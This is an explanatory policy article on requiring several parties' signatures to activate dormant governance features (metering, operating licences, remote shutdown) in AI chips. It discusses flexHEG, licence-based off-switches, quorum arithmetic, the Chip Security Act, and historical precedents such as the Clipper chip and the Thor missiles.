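# Requiring several parties' signatures to switch on governance features in AI chips

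## Dormant governance features and the problem of a single key-holder

AI chips, also called accelerators, are processors designed to train and run AI models. Policy researchers have proposed building governance features into them, meaning functions that serve a government or other rule-maker, such as a counter of the computation done or a lock that only a licensed user can open. A manufacturer could sell chips with these features dormant until a command turns them on. Under multi-party activation, a chip would accept that command only with digital signatures from several parties, such as governments, regulators and manufacturers, so none of them could activate the features alone. Nobody appears to have deployed such a scheme on AI chips. The argument for sharing control starts from the fact that one company now controls the commands a chip accepts.

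### What the features do

Metering means counting how much computation a chip has done. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report any AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, 2025). A single chip doing 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the peak rate of Nvidia's H100, would need some 3,000 years to do that many, while 100,000 such chips would need about twelve days. One chip's meter is therefore of little use on its own, and a regulator would have to add up readings from many chips and be sure that none was missing.

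An operating licence is a signed message without which the chip stops or slows down. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, sketches a security module on the chip that checks for up-to-date firmware (the low-level software that runs the chip) and, where the rules require one, a current licence. If either is missing, the module stops the chip from running. The licence would need periodic renewal, like a software subscription.

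An attestation is a statement about a chip's identity, firmware or activity, signed by the chip so that others can check it. A company could use attestations to prove how much computation a training run took without handing over its data or model.

Of these features, metering and attestation produce information, while licensing can stop work. Some proposals would allow shutdowns on a large scale. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide "Compute Pause Button" and suggests hardware that could shut down large clusters, remotely or automatically, when they pass a set threshold. Whoever could activate that mechanism could shut down other people's data centres.

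Governance features would ship switched off mainly because hardware is slow to change. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to make the security features strong enough, and nobody can add a missing circuit to a chip already sold. The rules that the features would enforce may not exist yet. O'Gara and colleagues argue that researchers cannot foresee which policies will prove desirable, and should build tools that governments and developers can later choose whether to use. CNAS also notes that features, once installed, "need not be used immediately". Leaving them dormant spares buyers the cost and the loss of privacy until someone has made the case for them. A later decision to switch them on would reach the chip as an activation message, which the chip must be able to tell from a forgery.

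### How a chip recognises an order

This can be done with standard cryptographic tools. The first is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash (256 bits for SHA-256, a common choice). The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash, so a hash can be used to identify a file.

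The second is a pair of keys. The private key is a large random number that its owner keeps secret. The owner computes the public key from the private key and can share it with anyone, because computing the private key from the public key is infeasible. The owner can use the private key to produce a digital signature on a message, and anyone with the public key can check the signature.

Schnorr's signature scheme shows how this is possible. Everyone shares a fixed number *g*, in a number system where raising *g* to a power is easy and recovering the power from the result is not. The private key is a secret number *x*, and the public key is *X* = *g*ˣ. To sign a message *m*, the signer picks a fresh random number *r*, computes *R* = *g*ʳ, hashes *R*, *X* and *m* together to get a number *c*, and computes *s* = *r* + *cx*. The signature is the pair (*R*, *s*). A checker who has *X* recomputes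 *c* and tests whether

*g*ˢ = *R* · *X*ᶜ

For a genuine signature the two sides are equal, since *g* raised to *r* + *cx* is *g*ʳ times (*g*ˣ)ᶜ. Altering the message changes *c*, so the equation no longer holds, and a forger without *x* has no practical way to find an *s* that satisfies it. The random *r* hides *x*, so publishing the signature does not reveal the private key. Firmware checks more often use RSA or ECDSA, which do the same job with different arithmetic.

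Chip makers use signatures to control which firmware their chips run. During manufacture, the maker permanently stores its public key, or a hash of it, in the chip. When the chip powers on, a small piece of unchangeable code runs first. It loads the firmware, hashes it and checks the attached signature against the stored key. The chip runs the firmware only if the check passes. Engineers call the part that does this check the root of trust, because everything that runs afterwards depends on it.

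The firmware signature check protects owners against malicious firmware, but it also lets the holder of one private key decide what a chip will run after it is sold. Even a buyer who keeps the chip in a guarded building on another continent cannot install firmware that the maker has not signed. The maker does not strictly need a dormant feature to impose a rule, because it can sign new firmware that contains the rule. CNAS suggests using firmware updates this way in the short term, to put an early form of operating licence on exported chips.

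Hardware makers have already sold products with parts that they unlock later. In January 2023, Intel launched Intel On Demand with its fourth-generation Xeon server processors. Some of these shipped with specialised circuits, for tasks such as compression and encryption, built in but disabled. A customer who paid received a licence file and loaded it into the processor, which authenticated the file and enabled the circuit. No customer could do this without Intel's approval. A dormant governance feature would need much the same mechanism, but while Intel's customers wanted the feature on, the owner of an AI chip may want a meter or a licence check to stay off. The owner would then have a reason to withhold the activation message from the chip or tamper with it. CNAS warns that commercial versions of these technologies do not usually withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to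 the hardware.

### Who is in control today

The closest thing to a working governance feature on AI chips is Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, software that data-centre operators use to monitor their Nvidia processors. It covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. When Nvidia first described it in December 2025, it was an optional service that customers installed themselves, and it could read a chip's state but not change it. Less than a year later, on 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the software for "neocloud" providers (cloud firms whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States. These providers will have to use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office of the US Commerce Department.

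The technical side also depends on a single party, Nvidia. According to Nvidia's introduction to the service, the software collects measurements from the chip, and the chip signs them with certificates that rest on Nvidia's root of trust. An Nvidia service then compares them with reference values that Nvidia produces when it builds the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail. This works on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but not on the older Hopper chips. Nvidia has published the monitoring software's code, so customers can see what it collects, but they still have to rely on Nvidia to tell them whether a chip is genuine.

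Congress may make location checks mandatory. The U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025) was introduced in the Senate on 8 May 2025, and a House version followed a week later. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved that version on 26 March 2026, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), and The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* page lists the vote as 42–0. The committee's text would give the Commerce Secretary up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips, as quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), which criticises the text. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism, which could be a periodic on-site audit, a ping-based location check or another option.

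A ping-based check measures how long a chip takes to return a signed reply to a challenge from a server at a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within ten milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres from the server.

In November 2026 the Chip Security Act was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a set of chip measures for the defence bill on 3 December, according to Politico as quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Scott's was the last approval needed to attach three export-control bills, and the full text is expected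 within days, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). That text will show whether the Chip Security Act is included. Bill Foster, an Illinois congressman who co-sponsors the act, told MIT Technology Review that he intends to propose a stricter law in the new year that would require licences to operate advanced AI chips.

Each of these arrangements puts a single party in control. Nvidia runs its own attestation service, and the act would let one government department choose the mechanism. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from a Georgetown University research centre, identifies a conflict of interest here and recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers for location checks. A single organisation would still run them, but it would no longer be the chip designer.

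### What one key-holder can do, or be made to do

Relying on a single trusted operator may be acceptable for reading out a chip's location, but it seems much less so for commands that can slow or stop the chip.

A government could compel a chip maker to use its key. In 2016 a US court ordered Apple to help the FBI by producing special iPhone software that would remove the limits on guessing a passcode. The FBI needed Apple because the phone would run only software that Apple had signed. Apple resisted, and the government dropped the case after finding another way into the phone, so the courts never settled how far such an order can go. A maker of AI chips could face a similar demand to activate licensing on chips it had sold abroad, perhaps in secret or during a trade dispute. Foreign buyers can foresee this before they buy. Governments could also use the features for surveillance, and O'Gara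 and colleagues warn that carelessly designed ones might let governments intrude on citizens' privacy and suppress legitimate activity.

The maker also has interests of its own. O'Gara and colleagues point out that customers have bought Nvidia's cheaper gaming processors in bulk and linked them together to train AI, in breach of the company's terms. They argue that companies have a reason to cooperate because hardware features could help them keep each product to its intended market. But to a customer, this means that a feature a regulator requested for safety could end up protecting the maker's prices.

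Commercial interest can also push towards leaving a feature off, because a sole key-holder that stands to lose sales has a motive to claim that activation is difficult. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the act's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them. Only Foster has given this account, there is no written record of it, and Nvidia did not respond to MIT Technology Review's request for comment.

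The private key could also be stolen. A chip can check that a signature is valid but not who made it, so a thief with a copy of the key could issue commands that the chip would accept as the maker's. In 2023 an extortion group published files stolen from the Taiwanese computer maker MSI, including private keys for signing the firmware of dozens of its products. Replacing a stolen key can be difficult because the matching public key may be permanently stored in hardware that customers already own. If chips need a licence to operate, the thief could disable them across whole data centres or issue licences to people the rules were meant to exclude.

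Nvidia opposes remote shutdown altogether. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) reported that the company said in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", since these would give hackers a way in. This is a strong argument against a switch that one stolen key can operate. Requiring more keys weakens the argument but doesn't eliminate it, because an attacker who finds a flaw in the circuit that checks signatures doesn't need a key.

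The proposed remedy for a compelled, self-interested or burgled key-holder is a quorum, or k-of-n rule. Each of *n* signers has its own private key, and the chip accepts an activation message only if at least *k* of them have signed it. In the ordinary arrangement, both numbers are one. Under a 3-of-5 rule, a court order against the manufacturer yields only one of the three required signatures, as does a burglary at a regulator. If two signers refuse or lose their keys, the other three can still act. Several published proposals for AI chips take this approach, including versions of flexHEG, a tamper-protected processor that would sit beside the AI chip and enforce rules on it.

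Requiring several signatures offers less protection if the signers are not independent. One government could order five companies under its jurisdiction to sign, and the chip would accept all five signatures as valid. The rule also lets signers block activation. If three of five signatures are required, any three signers can keep the feature dormant by withholding theirs, whatever the reason for activating it.

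## Deciding what the signatures authorise

If signers withhold their signatures, a dormant feature stays off under one design, but under another the chips would shut down. The outcome depends on which commands need signatures, so designers have to decide this before they choose the signers. The evidence on this question consists of published designs and some arithmetic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), an engineering review of 20 proposed mechanisms, rates multi-party control of training runs "speculative" and finds that no prototype exists.

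### Four kinds of command

Four kinds of command could need signatures. An activation message turns a feature on. A rule change alters what the feature does, for instance by lowering the amount of computation a company may do without a licence. A renewal extends a chip's permission to operate, either in general or for one job, such as a large training run. A deactivation message turns the feature off.

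These commands can require different quorums. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the engineering volume of the flexHEG proposal, allows different types of update to require approval from different parties. It also allows an update to change the rules for accepting later updates. Signers could then admit a new member or raise the quorum without replacing any hardware, but they could also hand control to a single party. It would make sense to require more signatures for changing these rules than for any other command.

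Deactivation rules can also cause problems. Suppose three of five signers must agree to switch a meter on or off. Three signers who favour the meter can then keep it running long after the emergency that justified it. If two of five were enough to switch it off, the two who had opposed activation could undo it the next day, so keeping the meter on would require four supporters.

A chip with an active meter runs as it did before, but a chip with an active licence check needs licences from then on. Each licence is another signed command, and the parties that sign it may not be the ones that signed the activation. For example, five governments could jointly activate licensing and leave one regulator to issue the licences. Requiring all five to sign the activation would then do little to protect chip owners from that regulator.

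### Signing once or signing repeatedly

Under one-off activation, a chip runs normally until the activation message arrives. The chip then checks the signatures, records the change in memory that survives a loss of power, and needs no further signatures. Under standing authorisation, a chip's permission to run expires after a certain time or amount of computation. Unless a fresh authorisation arrives, the chip stops or falls back to a restricted mode.

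One-off activation is gentler on owners, but they can easily evade it because messages reach a chip through equipment they control. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) considers an expiring licence the only reliable remote off-switch, because the owner could block any stop signal. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) makes the same argument about chips that are shielded, offline and in unknown locations. The argument applies equally to a message that turns a feature on.

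A regulator could get round this by demanding an attestation that the feature is active and penalising owners who can't produce one. That might work for data centres the regulator knows about, but not for smuggled chips. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, argues that location tracking should always be on for this reason, and that chips should have to attest to their location to function. Location tracking seems a poor candidate for a dormant feature, because someone who smuggles a chip abroad while the feature is dormant has no reason to deliver the activation message.

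The alternative is to use expiry to discourage owners from avoiding activation. If a chip will stop next month without a fresh signed message, its owner has a strong reason to fetch that message even if it also switches on a meter, provided that expiry is worse for the owner than the meter. But the chip cannot detect why a message failed to arrive, so it stops whether the owner blocked the message or the signers refused to sign it. Expiry therefore also gives signers the power to stop the chips. A baseline ruleset, a restricted mode that the chip always keeps, would limit this power, but it would have to be restrictive enough that owners still preferred to update.

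### How many refusals it takes

If a command needs *k* of *n* signatures, it takes at least *n* − *k* + 1 refusals to block it, because that leaves only *k* − 1 willing signers. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) gives the figure as *n* − *k*, which is one too low. Under a 2-of-3 rule, for example, a single refusal still leaves the two signatures needed.

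| Rule | Signatures needed | Refusals that block | One-off activation | Standing authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 1 | 3 | Any one signer can turn the feature on; only all three together can keep it dormant | Any one signer can keep the chips running; only all three together can stop them |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 | Any two can turn the feature on; any two can keep it dormant | Any two can keep the chips running; any two can stop them |
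| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 | Only all three together can turn the feature on; any one can keep it dormant | Only all three together can keep the chips running; any one can stop them |

The number of signatures a command needs (*k*) and the number of refusals that block it always add up to *n* + 1, so raising one lowers the other. An owner who fears interference should want a high *k* under one-off activation and a low *k* under standing authorisation. Under standing authorisation, a 3-of-3 rule lets any one signer switch off every chip by refusing to sign, even though it sounds like the most cautious choice.

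Accidents follow the same pattern. Suppose chips need fresh signatures every week, and each signer independently misses 1% of the deadlines because of technical faults. Under a 3-of-3 rule, the chance of at least one stoppage in a year is 79%. Under 2-of-3 it is about 1.5%, and under 1-of-3 about 0.005%. If the chips instead needed only a one-off activation, the 3-of-3 rule would carry a 3% chance of delay in total. These figures assume no grace period, and a sensible design would have one. Petrie suggests licences that last long enough, perhaps days, for operators to restore a broken connection or deliver new licences by satellite or on a physical storage device.

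Aarne and Petrie reverse the signature requirement to protect owners. A chip can run with a licence from any one of several major states, so disabling it requires all of them to withhold licences. With five such states, a company in a trade dispute with four of them could keep working as long as the fifth kept signing. But the licences could not restrain the issuing states, since each could license its own chips whatever the others thought. They would still work against a thief or a terrorist group that no major state was willing to license.

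The same two researchers also consider the opposite arrangement, in which each bloc of states can disable much of the others' AI computing power through operating licences. They don't expect the blocs to do this regularly, but the threat would give states that had fallen behind in AI some leverage to make the leaders slow down or share their technology. Both arrangements could use identical hardware, with a different number stored as the quorum. Neither is close to being built. According to Ansari, people have proposed making remote disablement depend on consensus among several jurisdictions, but nobody has designed such a system in detail.

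### What signers would sign in the published designs

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, describes a simple form of standing authorisation in *d/acc* (2025). Industrial-scale AI hardware would contain a trusted chip and would keep running only if the chip received signatures every week from each of three major international bodies, at least one of them not affiliated with a military. The aim is to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Buterin would favour this only if convinced that making AI users and companies legally liable for harm was not enough.

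The weekly signatures would be valid for every device, so the signers could not keep one chip running without authorising all the others. Buterin sees this as protection against exemptions, particularly for armed forces. Chips could also require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public ledger, so that the signers could not authorise anyone in secret. But under a 3-of-3 rule, any one of the three bodies could start the worldwide pause by declining to sign, while under a 2-of-3 rule two of them would have to refuse.

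*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) sets out a different scheme, which licenses chips individually and which a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update. Each licence is a small signed file containing one chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the basic time steps of a processor. The chip checks the signature, confirms that the file contains its own identity number, and accepts the licence only if the licence number is higher than any already used. It then counts down the allowance and halts at zero. Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last just under six days at two billion cycles a second, roughly the top speed of an H100.

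Because each licence is a file, owners could stockpile them, and a refusal to sign would then take effect only when the stock ran out. Petrie suggests that regulators issue more licences only after seeing proof that a chip has used its old ones. To guard against the theft of a regulator's private key, the chip could require signatures from several regulators, or from a fraction of them such as two-thirds.

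Petrie's later design moves the check from firmware into the circuitry. Thousands of small security blocks are spread across the chip, and each controls some essential operation, such as addition or the routing of data. When a block needs permission, it generates a new 128-bit random number, and the authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for that number. An old licence is useless because the block will almost certainly never generate the same number again. (The firmware design falls back on a similar exchange for chips that have no secure memory for recording used licences.) To run a chip without permission, an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

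This would require a very large number of signatures. One of Petrie's calculations assumes a million chips with a thousand blocks each and two licences per block per day, which comes to two billion licences a day. If three parties had to sign every licence, each would need to produce about 23,000 signatures a second, whereas Buterin's scheme needs three signatures a week for the whole world. A signer could reduce the load by signing one message that covered many random numbers, but every block would then need extra circuitry to find its own number in the message. Either way, people could not consider each request, so servers would sign automatically and people would mainly decide when to stop them. Petrie leaves open who the authorisers should be, and mentions approval by several independent parties as future work.

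In FlexHEG, the signatures authorise rules instead. A tamper-proof enclosure holds the AI chip, its memory and a second processor, called the guarantee processor. Everything going into or out of the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can count operations, sign statements about them and block those that break a rule. If sensors detect an intrusion, the device erases its secret keys and can also blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the AI chip. Petrie and colleagues want the whole design to be open source so that rival governments could inspect it. They wrote their report for ARIA, a British government agency that funds research.

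The guarantee processor's rules are part of its firmware, so changing them means installing a signed update. The interim report *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), which describes an earlier version of the proposal, requires signatures from *k* of *n* authorised parties on every update. If the owner goes about three months without installing an update, the guarantee processor blocks the AI chip. The report acknowledges that this could force users to accept ever more restrictive rules. It proposes the signature requirement as one safeguard and a permanent right to return to a baseline ruleset as another. In 2024 developers were building a proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit, though they did not intend it to meet all the security requirements.

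David Dalrymple, known as davidad, who developed the original flexHEG concept, wants rules that can change much faster. In his talk *flexHEG*, he suggests an update "every 10 minutes maybe", so that governments could respond to an AI emergency. Officials from several governments could not debate 144 rulesets a day, so they would have to agree in advance which events trigger which rules, or let automated systems sign. Two of his other requirements would limit the signers. They would have to disclose their policies, with no secret way to shut someone down, and they could pass updates that permanently rule out certain kinds of future restriction.

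The chip checks only the signature, not how a group reached its decision. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes that people affected by an AI agent contribute money for or against letting it run. A formula gives more weight to many small contributors than to a few rich ones, and the result sets the agent's computing budget for the next period. The hardware receives only a signed licence stating the model, the budget and the dates. The paper concludes that whoever holds the signing key "is the governance authority", whether that is a regulator, an escrow agent or a group of representatives who must sign together. A single official who held the key could sign a licence for an agent that the contributors had voted to halt, and the hardware would run it.

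Most of these designs apply to chips or AI agents already in use, not to dormant features. Buterin's weekly signatures and the licences in Petrie's off-switch would be required from a chip's first day of use, and Chandra and colleagues are concerned with AI agents already in service. These proposals offer a mechanism that a dormant licensing feature could use once activated. Petrie's firmware design is somewhat closer, because it could add licensing to chips that customers already own, but the manufacturer would be adding a new feature rather than activating one that the buyer knew about. FlexHEG fits best, because a device could start out only verifying claims, and a later update, signed by the quorum, could add rules for it to enforce. That update would serve as the activation message. Since updates are compulsory, though, the owner would be subject to a standing authorisation from the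 start.

### One command for every chip, or one for each

The signatures can authorise a fleet-wide command, which is a single signed message that every chip accepts, like Buterin's weekly signatures or a flexHEG ruleset. They can also authorise a per-device command, which names one chip or responds to a random number from that chip, as Petrie's licences do.

The main attraction of fleet-wide commands is that they make it hard to single anyone out. Signers who want to stop one company's chips have to stop everyone's, including those in their own countries. But a rule that applies to everyone can still hurt only a few. Aarne and Petrie point out that a group of states with enough votes could throttle a type of chip or AI model used mainly by one rival. Signers would therefore have to check what a rule does as well as whom it addresses.

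Fleet-wide messages also suit data centres that are cut off from outside networks. The same message works everywhere, so a satellite could broadcast it, and a one-way link could carry it in without letting any data out. Random-number licences need traffic in both directions. Petrie estimates that sending out the numbers takes about 10 kilobytes and accepts that this may worry operators of isolated data centres, who would have to make sure that nobody used the channel to leak secrets. But a broadcast cannot be tied to a random number that a particular chip has just generated, so a weekly authorisation would need a date or serial number to prevent reuse, and the chip would need a clock that its owner could not turn back.

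Per-device commands can address what Aarne and Petrie call the "missing chips problem". A government that has agreed to limits on AI could report some of its chips as lost and secretly move them to a hidden data centre. As long as chips sometimes go missing, other governments could not be sure it was lying. With per-device licences, the signers could cut off the missing chips and leave the rest running, whereas a fleet-wide authorisation would keep the hidden chips running too.

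Signers who can cut off a missing chip can also cut off a political opponent's chip. Some security measures introduce this power unintentionally. For example, Petrie suggests using different authorisation keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage from a stolen key. If one batch went entirely to one customer, the signers could cut off that customer by withholding signatures made with that batch's keys.

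The quorum also determines whether the remedy for missing chips works. If any one state's licence is enough to run a chip, a government that pretended to lose its chips can license them itself. Cutting them off requires a rule of at least two signatures, and more if that government has allies among the signers. But raising *k* reduces the number of states that must refuse to sign in order to disable an honest owner's chip, from all five under a 1-of-5 rule to three under a 3-of-5 rule. The other states would also want evidence that nobody had secretly licensed the missing chips. Petrie and colleagues note that it is harder to prove that no licence was issued than that one was, because the licence itself proves that it was issued.

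## Choosing who signs and how many must agree

The effect of a 3-of-5 rule depends on who the five signers are, and several proposals leave that choice open. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which argues for limits on the computing power available to AI, suggests in a note that chips could require messages from N of M "different governors". *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that with flexHEG anyone from a chip's owner to a quorum of states could set the rules. Guidance on whom to choose comes from a few more detailed proposals, two twentieth-century government schemes that divided control between key-holders, and some arithmetic.

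### The candidates

States that have joined a treaty on AI are the obvious candidates to sign, because they have the authority to make an activation binding and can punish anyone who ignores it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty that would halt work towards AI much more capable than humans. The United States and China would be the first members of its executive council, and other states with power or leverage over AI development could join later. Only a small number of parties would have to agree to an amendment, so that the treaty can adapt quickly. The council's members would be natural signers, although the proposal describes a treaty and not a system of signing keys.

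No court can order the United States or China to sign. Smaller states are easier to pressure because a powerful ally can threaten their trade or military protection. States also have interests of their own, and Petrie and colleagues warn that letting states grant themselves permissions could undermine international rules.

Who holds each state's key affects how easily its leader can use it. *Governable AI* (2025) describes a design for holding AI systems to signed rules, in which each authorised person plugs a USB device containing a private key into a signing terminal. The design can require signatures from any M of N such people. The paper's example is a parliamentary majority, which would take 51 devices in a parliament of 100 members. A prime minister could not then order activation alone, but activation in an emergency would have to wait for a vote.

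A national regulator would bring legal authority and established procedures. It may already keep records of who owns which chips, and owners can often challenge its decisions in court. Its signature could certify that an activation is lawful in its own country. But the government can usually replace the regulator's head, change its mandate or give it orders. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), for example, answers to the Commerce Secretary, whom the president can dismiss at will. A law that makes an agency's head hard to dismiss gives some protection, but legislators can repeal it.

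The manufacturer knows best what a command will do to its chips. It could test an activation message on spare hardware and refuse to sign one that would crash a data centre. It would still have influence if it were left off the panel, because it also writes and signs the firmware. Aarne and Petrie think some multinational companies might have enough leverage to negotiate a vote.

There are few such companies to choose from. *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that the most advanced AI chips come essentially from one designer, Nvidia, and one fabricator, TSMC. American courts can give orders to Nvidia. Giving TSMC a key would add a signer under Taiwan's government, although American export rules already limit which chips TSMC can make for whom.

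An international body, such as a treaty's secretariat, would have no chips of its own to exempt and no products to sell. Its member states could still influence it through its budget and their choice of director. The country that hosts it could also seize its signing key, even if a treaty forbids this. A civil body, such as a university consortium or a charity, normally has no legal immunity, so it must obey the courts wherever it operates.

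The affected public could also have a say, as in the contribution scheme of Chandra and colleagues. Under their scheme, an AI agent needs a minimum level of support before it can run, which makes it harder for a small group to authorise the agent when few others take part.

### Whether the signers are independent

A chip only counts valid signatures. A quorum therefore gives its full protection only if the signers are independent, meaning that no single order, bribe or break-in yields more than one signature.

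Signers can be independent with respect to one threat and not another. If a US regulator and a US manufacturer keep their keys in different buildings, a burglar has to break into both. But the US government could instruct the regulator to sign and use a court order or an emergency law to make the manufacturer sign too, so requiring both signatures may protect against the government no better than requiring one.

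The Clipper chip had this weakness. The US government announced it in April 1993 to encrypt telephone calls while letting investigators with legal authority decrypt them. Each chip had its own 80-bit key. The government split the key into two components and gave one to each of two escrow agents, who were to release them only for lawful wiretaps. Each component was itself an 80-bit number, and combining the two produced the key. NIST's *Responses to Questions from the Senate Subcommittee on Technology and the Law* (1994) explains that one component alone reveals nothing about the key. If each agent had instead held half of the key, a thief with one half would have had only 40 bits left to guess. Clipper therefore had a 2-of-2 rule, though for decrypting calls rather than signing commands.

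One agent was the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, and the other was a division of the Treasury. Both were in the executive branch, and the president could dismiss the head of either. The Attorney General, another presidential appointee, was responsible for choosing the agents, according to NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994). A spy who bribed a clerk at NIST would still have needed the Treasury's component, but a president could have ordered both agencies to hand over their components.

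The government also split the "family key", which was common to all Clipper chips and let investigators read a chip's serial number. The Justice Department held one part and the FBI held the other, although the FBI is part of the Justice Department.

At the time, ten industry organisations and 199 individuals told NIST that the system might infringe individual rights, and some commenters argued that the government could not act as an independent escrow agent. NIST replied that the technical benefits for federal users did not depend on who the agents were. This was true of the encryption, but the choice of agents determined whom the split could protect people from. Even this limited separation would cost an estimated $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run.

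By June 1994 officials were considering escrow agents outside the Cabinet departments. Others had suggested a private company or the courts. Judges do not take orders from the president, but it was unclear whether the US Constitution would let them hold the keys, because that is a job for the executive branch.

A second precedent comes from nuclear weapons. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares multi-party control of AI chips to permissive action links, which are coded locks on nuclear weapons. But a single government normally controls all the codes. The 60 Thor missiles deployed in Britain between 1959 and 1963 are a closer match because two governments each held a key.

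Under an agreement of 22 February 1958, the missiles could be launched only if the British and American governments both agreed. *The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000) describes how this worked. A Royal Air Force officer's key started the launch sequence, and a US Air Force officer's key armed the warhead. British orders came from the Air Ministry through Bomber Command, while American orders came from Strategic Air Command through its 7th Air Division. Neither the president nor the prime minister could order the other country's officer to turn his key. With Clipper, by contrast, both chains of command ended at the White House.

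The British veto was stronger than the American one. According to Hansard (1983), the record of the British Parliament, Britain owned and manned the missiles, apart from a small American force that had custody of the warheads. That force also received the American orders to release them, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Since only one American took part in each launch, Twigge and Scott find it "virtually inconceivable" that the United States could have overridden the British veto. But they think it just possible that British crews could have armed missiles without the Americans. In 1960 a British launch officer accidentally armed one by leaning on the American keyway, and engineers then began fixing the fault on all the missiles.

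The pressure to react quickly weakened American control further. Under the original plan, the warheads would have been in storage, and preparing the missiles would have taken 24 to 57 hours. With the warheads already fitted, it took 15 minutes, and after a decision in May 1960 crews kept them on the missiles. Christian Herter, the US Secretary of State, was warned that the only real American control would then be one of the two firing keys, and that Britain could claim custody on the same grounds.

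Thor shows that the signer with physical control of the equipment may have the stronger position, whatever the terms of the agreement. Data-centre owners will usually have physical control of AI chips, and they may not be signers.

Having many signers does not guarantee that they decide independently. Aarne and Petrie consider giving each state several votes, cast by separate representatives who could disagree, but they expect each state to make its representatives vote the same way.

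The public vote that Chandra and colleagues propose has a similar weakness, because one person can gain influence by posing as several. Their formula takes the square root of each contribution, adds up the roots and squares the total. Five supporters who give 4 units each count for (5 × 2)² = 100, which outweighs one opponent who gives 36 units and counts for 36. If that opponent posed as nine people giving 4 units each, the same money would count for (9 × 2)² = 324. The scheme assumes that another system has already checked that each participant is a different person.

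### Unanimity or a supermajority

Aarne and Petrie compare two ways of approving changes to flexHEG's rules. In the first, a small group of approvers, probably major states or blocs of states, must all sign. In the second, member states vote, perhaps with unequal numbers of votes, and a supermajority is enough.

Unanimity protects against abuse, because no group can impose a rule on an approver that objects to it. But it also means that the most risk-tolerant approver decides when to tighten the rules. Suppose each of five approvers would accept a limit on AI training once they put the chance of a disaster above a certain threshold, and the thresholds are 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%. If all five must sign, they won't adopt the limit until the estimated chance passes 20%. Under a 3-of-5 rule, they would adopt it once the estimate passes 5%. Adding a sixth approver to the unanimous group can raise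 the threshold for adoption but never lower it, and it slows negotiations.

When somebody proposes to relax a limit, however, the most cautious approver can keep it in place by refusing to sign.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* raises a related concern about chips that would start a job only after every party had signed it. Requiring every signature spreads power because no party can act alone, but it could also give each party enormous power to veto technical advances.

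Major states would probably demand a veto anyway. A state with fewer than *n* − *k* + 1 votes couldn't block a change alone, so it would have to worry about the others combining against it, either over a political dispute or to force the leading AI developer to share its technology. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to bargain for enough votes to make them approvers in practice.

Weighted voting can create vetoes that are not obvious from the number of votes. In a system with ten votes and a quorum of seven, for example, the United States and China might have four votes each while all other states share two. Either of the two large states could block any change, because everyone else would have only six votes. Together they would have eight, so the other states' two votes could never affect the result. If the quorum were nine, the United States and China would need at least one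 of those votes.

Smaller states may see little reason to cooperate with rules they cannot influence. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting them act as one collective approver. For example, a bloc of 30 states could divide its key so that any 20 members together could produce its signature. The chip would receive one signature from the bloc, just as it would from a major state. Members would share a veto, but the bloc could sign over the objections of up to ten of them.

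States also have reasons to accept a supermajority. A state that cannot predict whether it will be in the minority might want the others to be able to restrain any one power that becomes dominant, even though it could turn out to be that power. A baseline ruleset would make losing a vote less harmful, since an outvoted state could refuse the new rules and fall back on the restricted mode. Aarne and Petrie doubt that this would satisfy major states, which would be unwilling to stay out of frontier AI research indefinitely. They also expect a baseline ruleset to be very hard to build into early versions of flexHEG.

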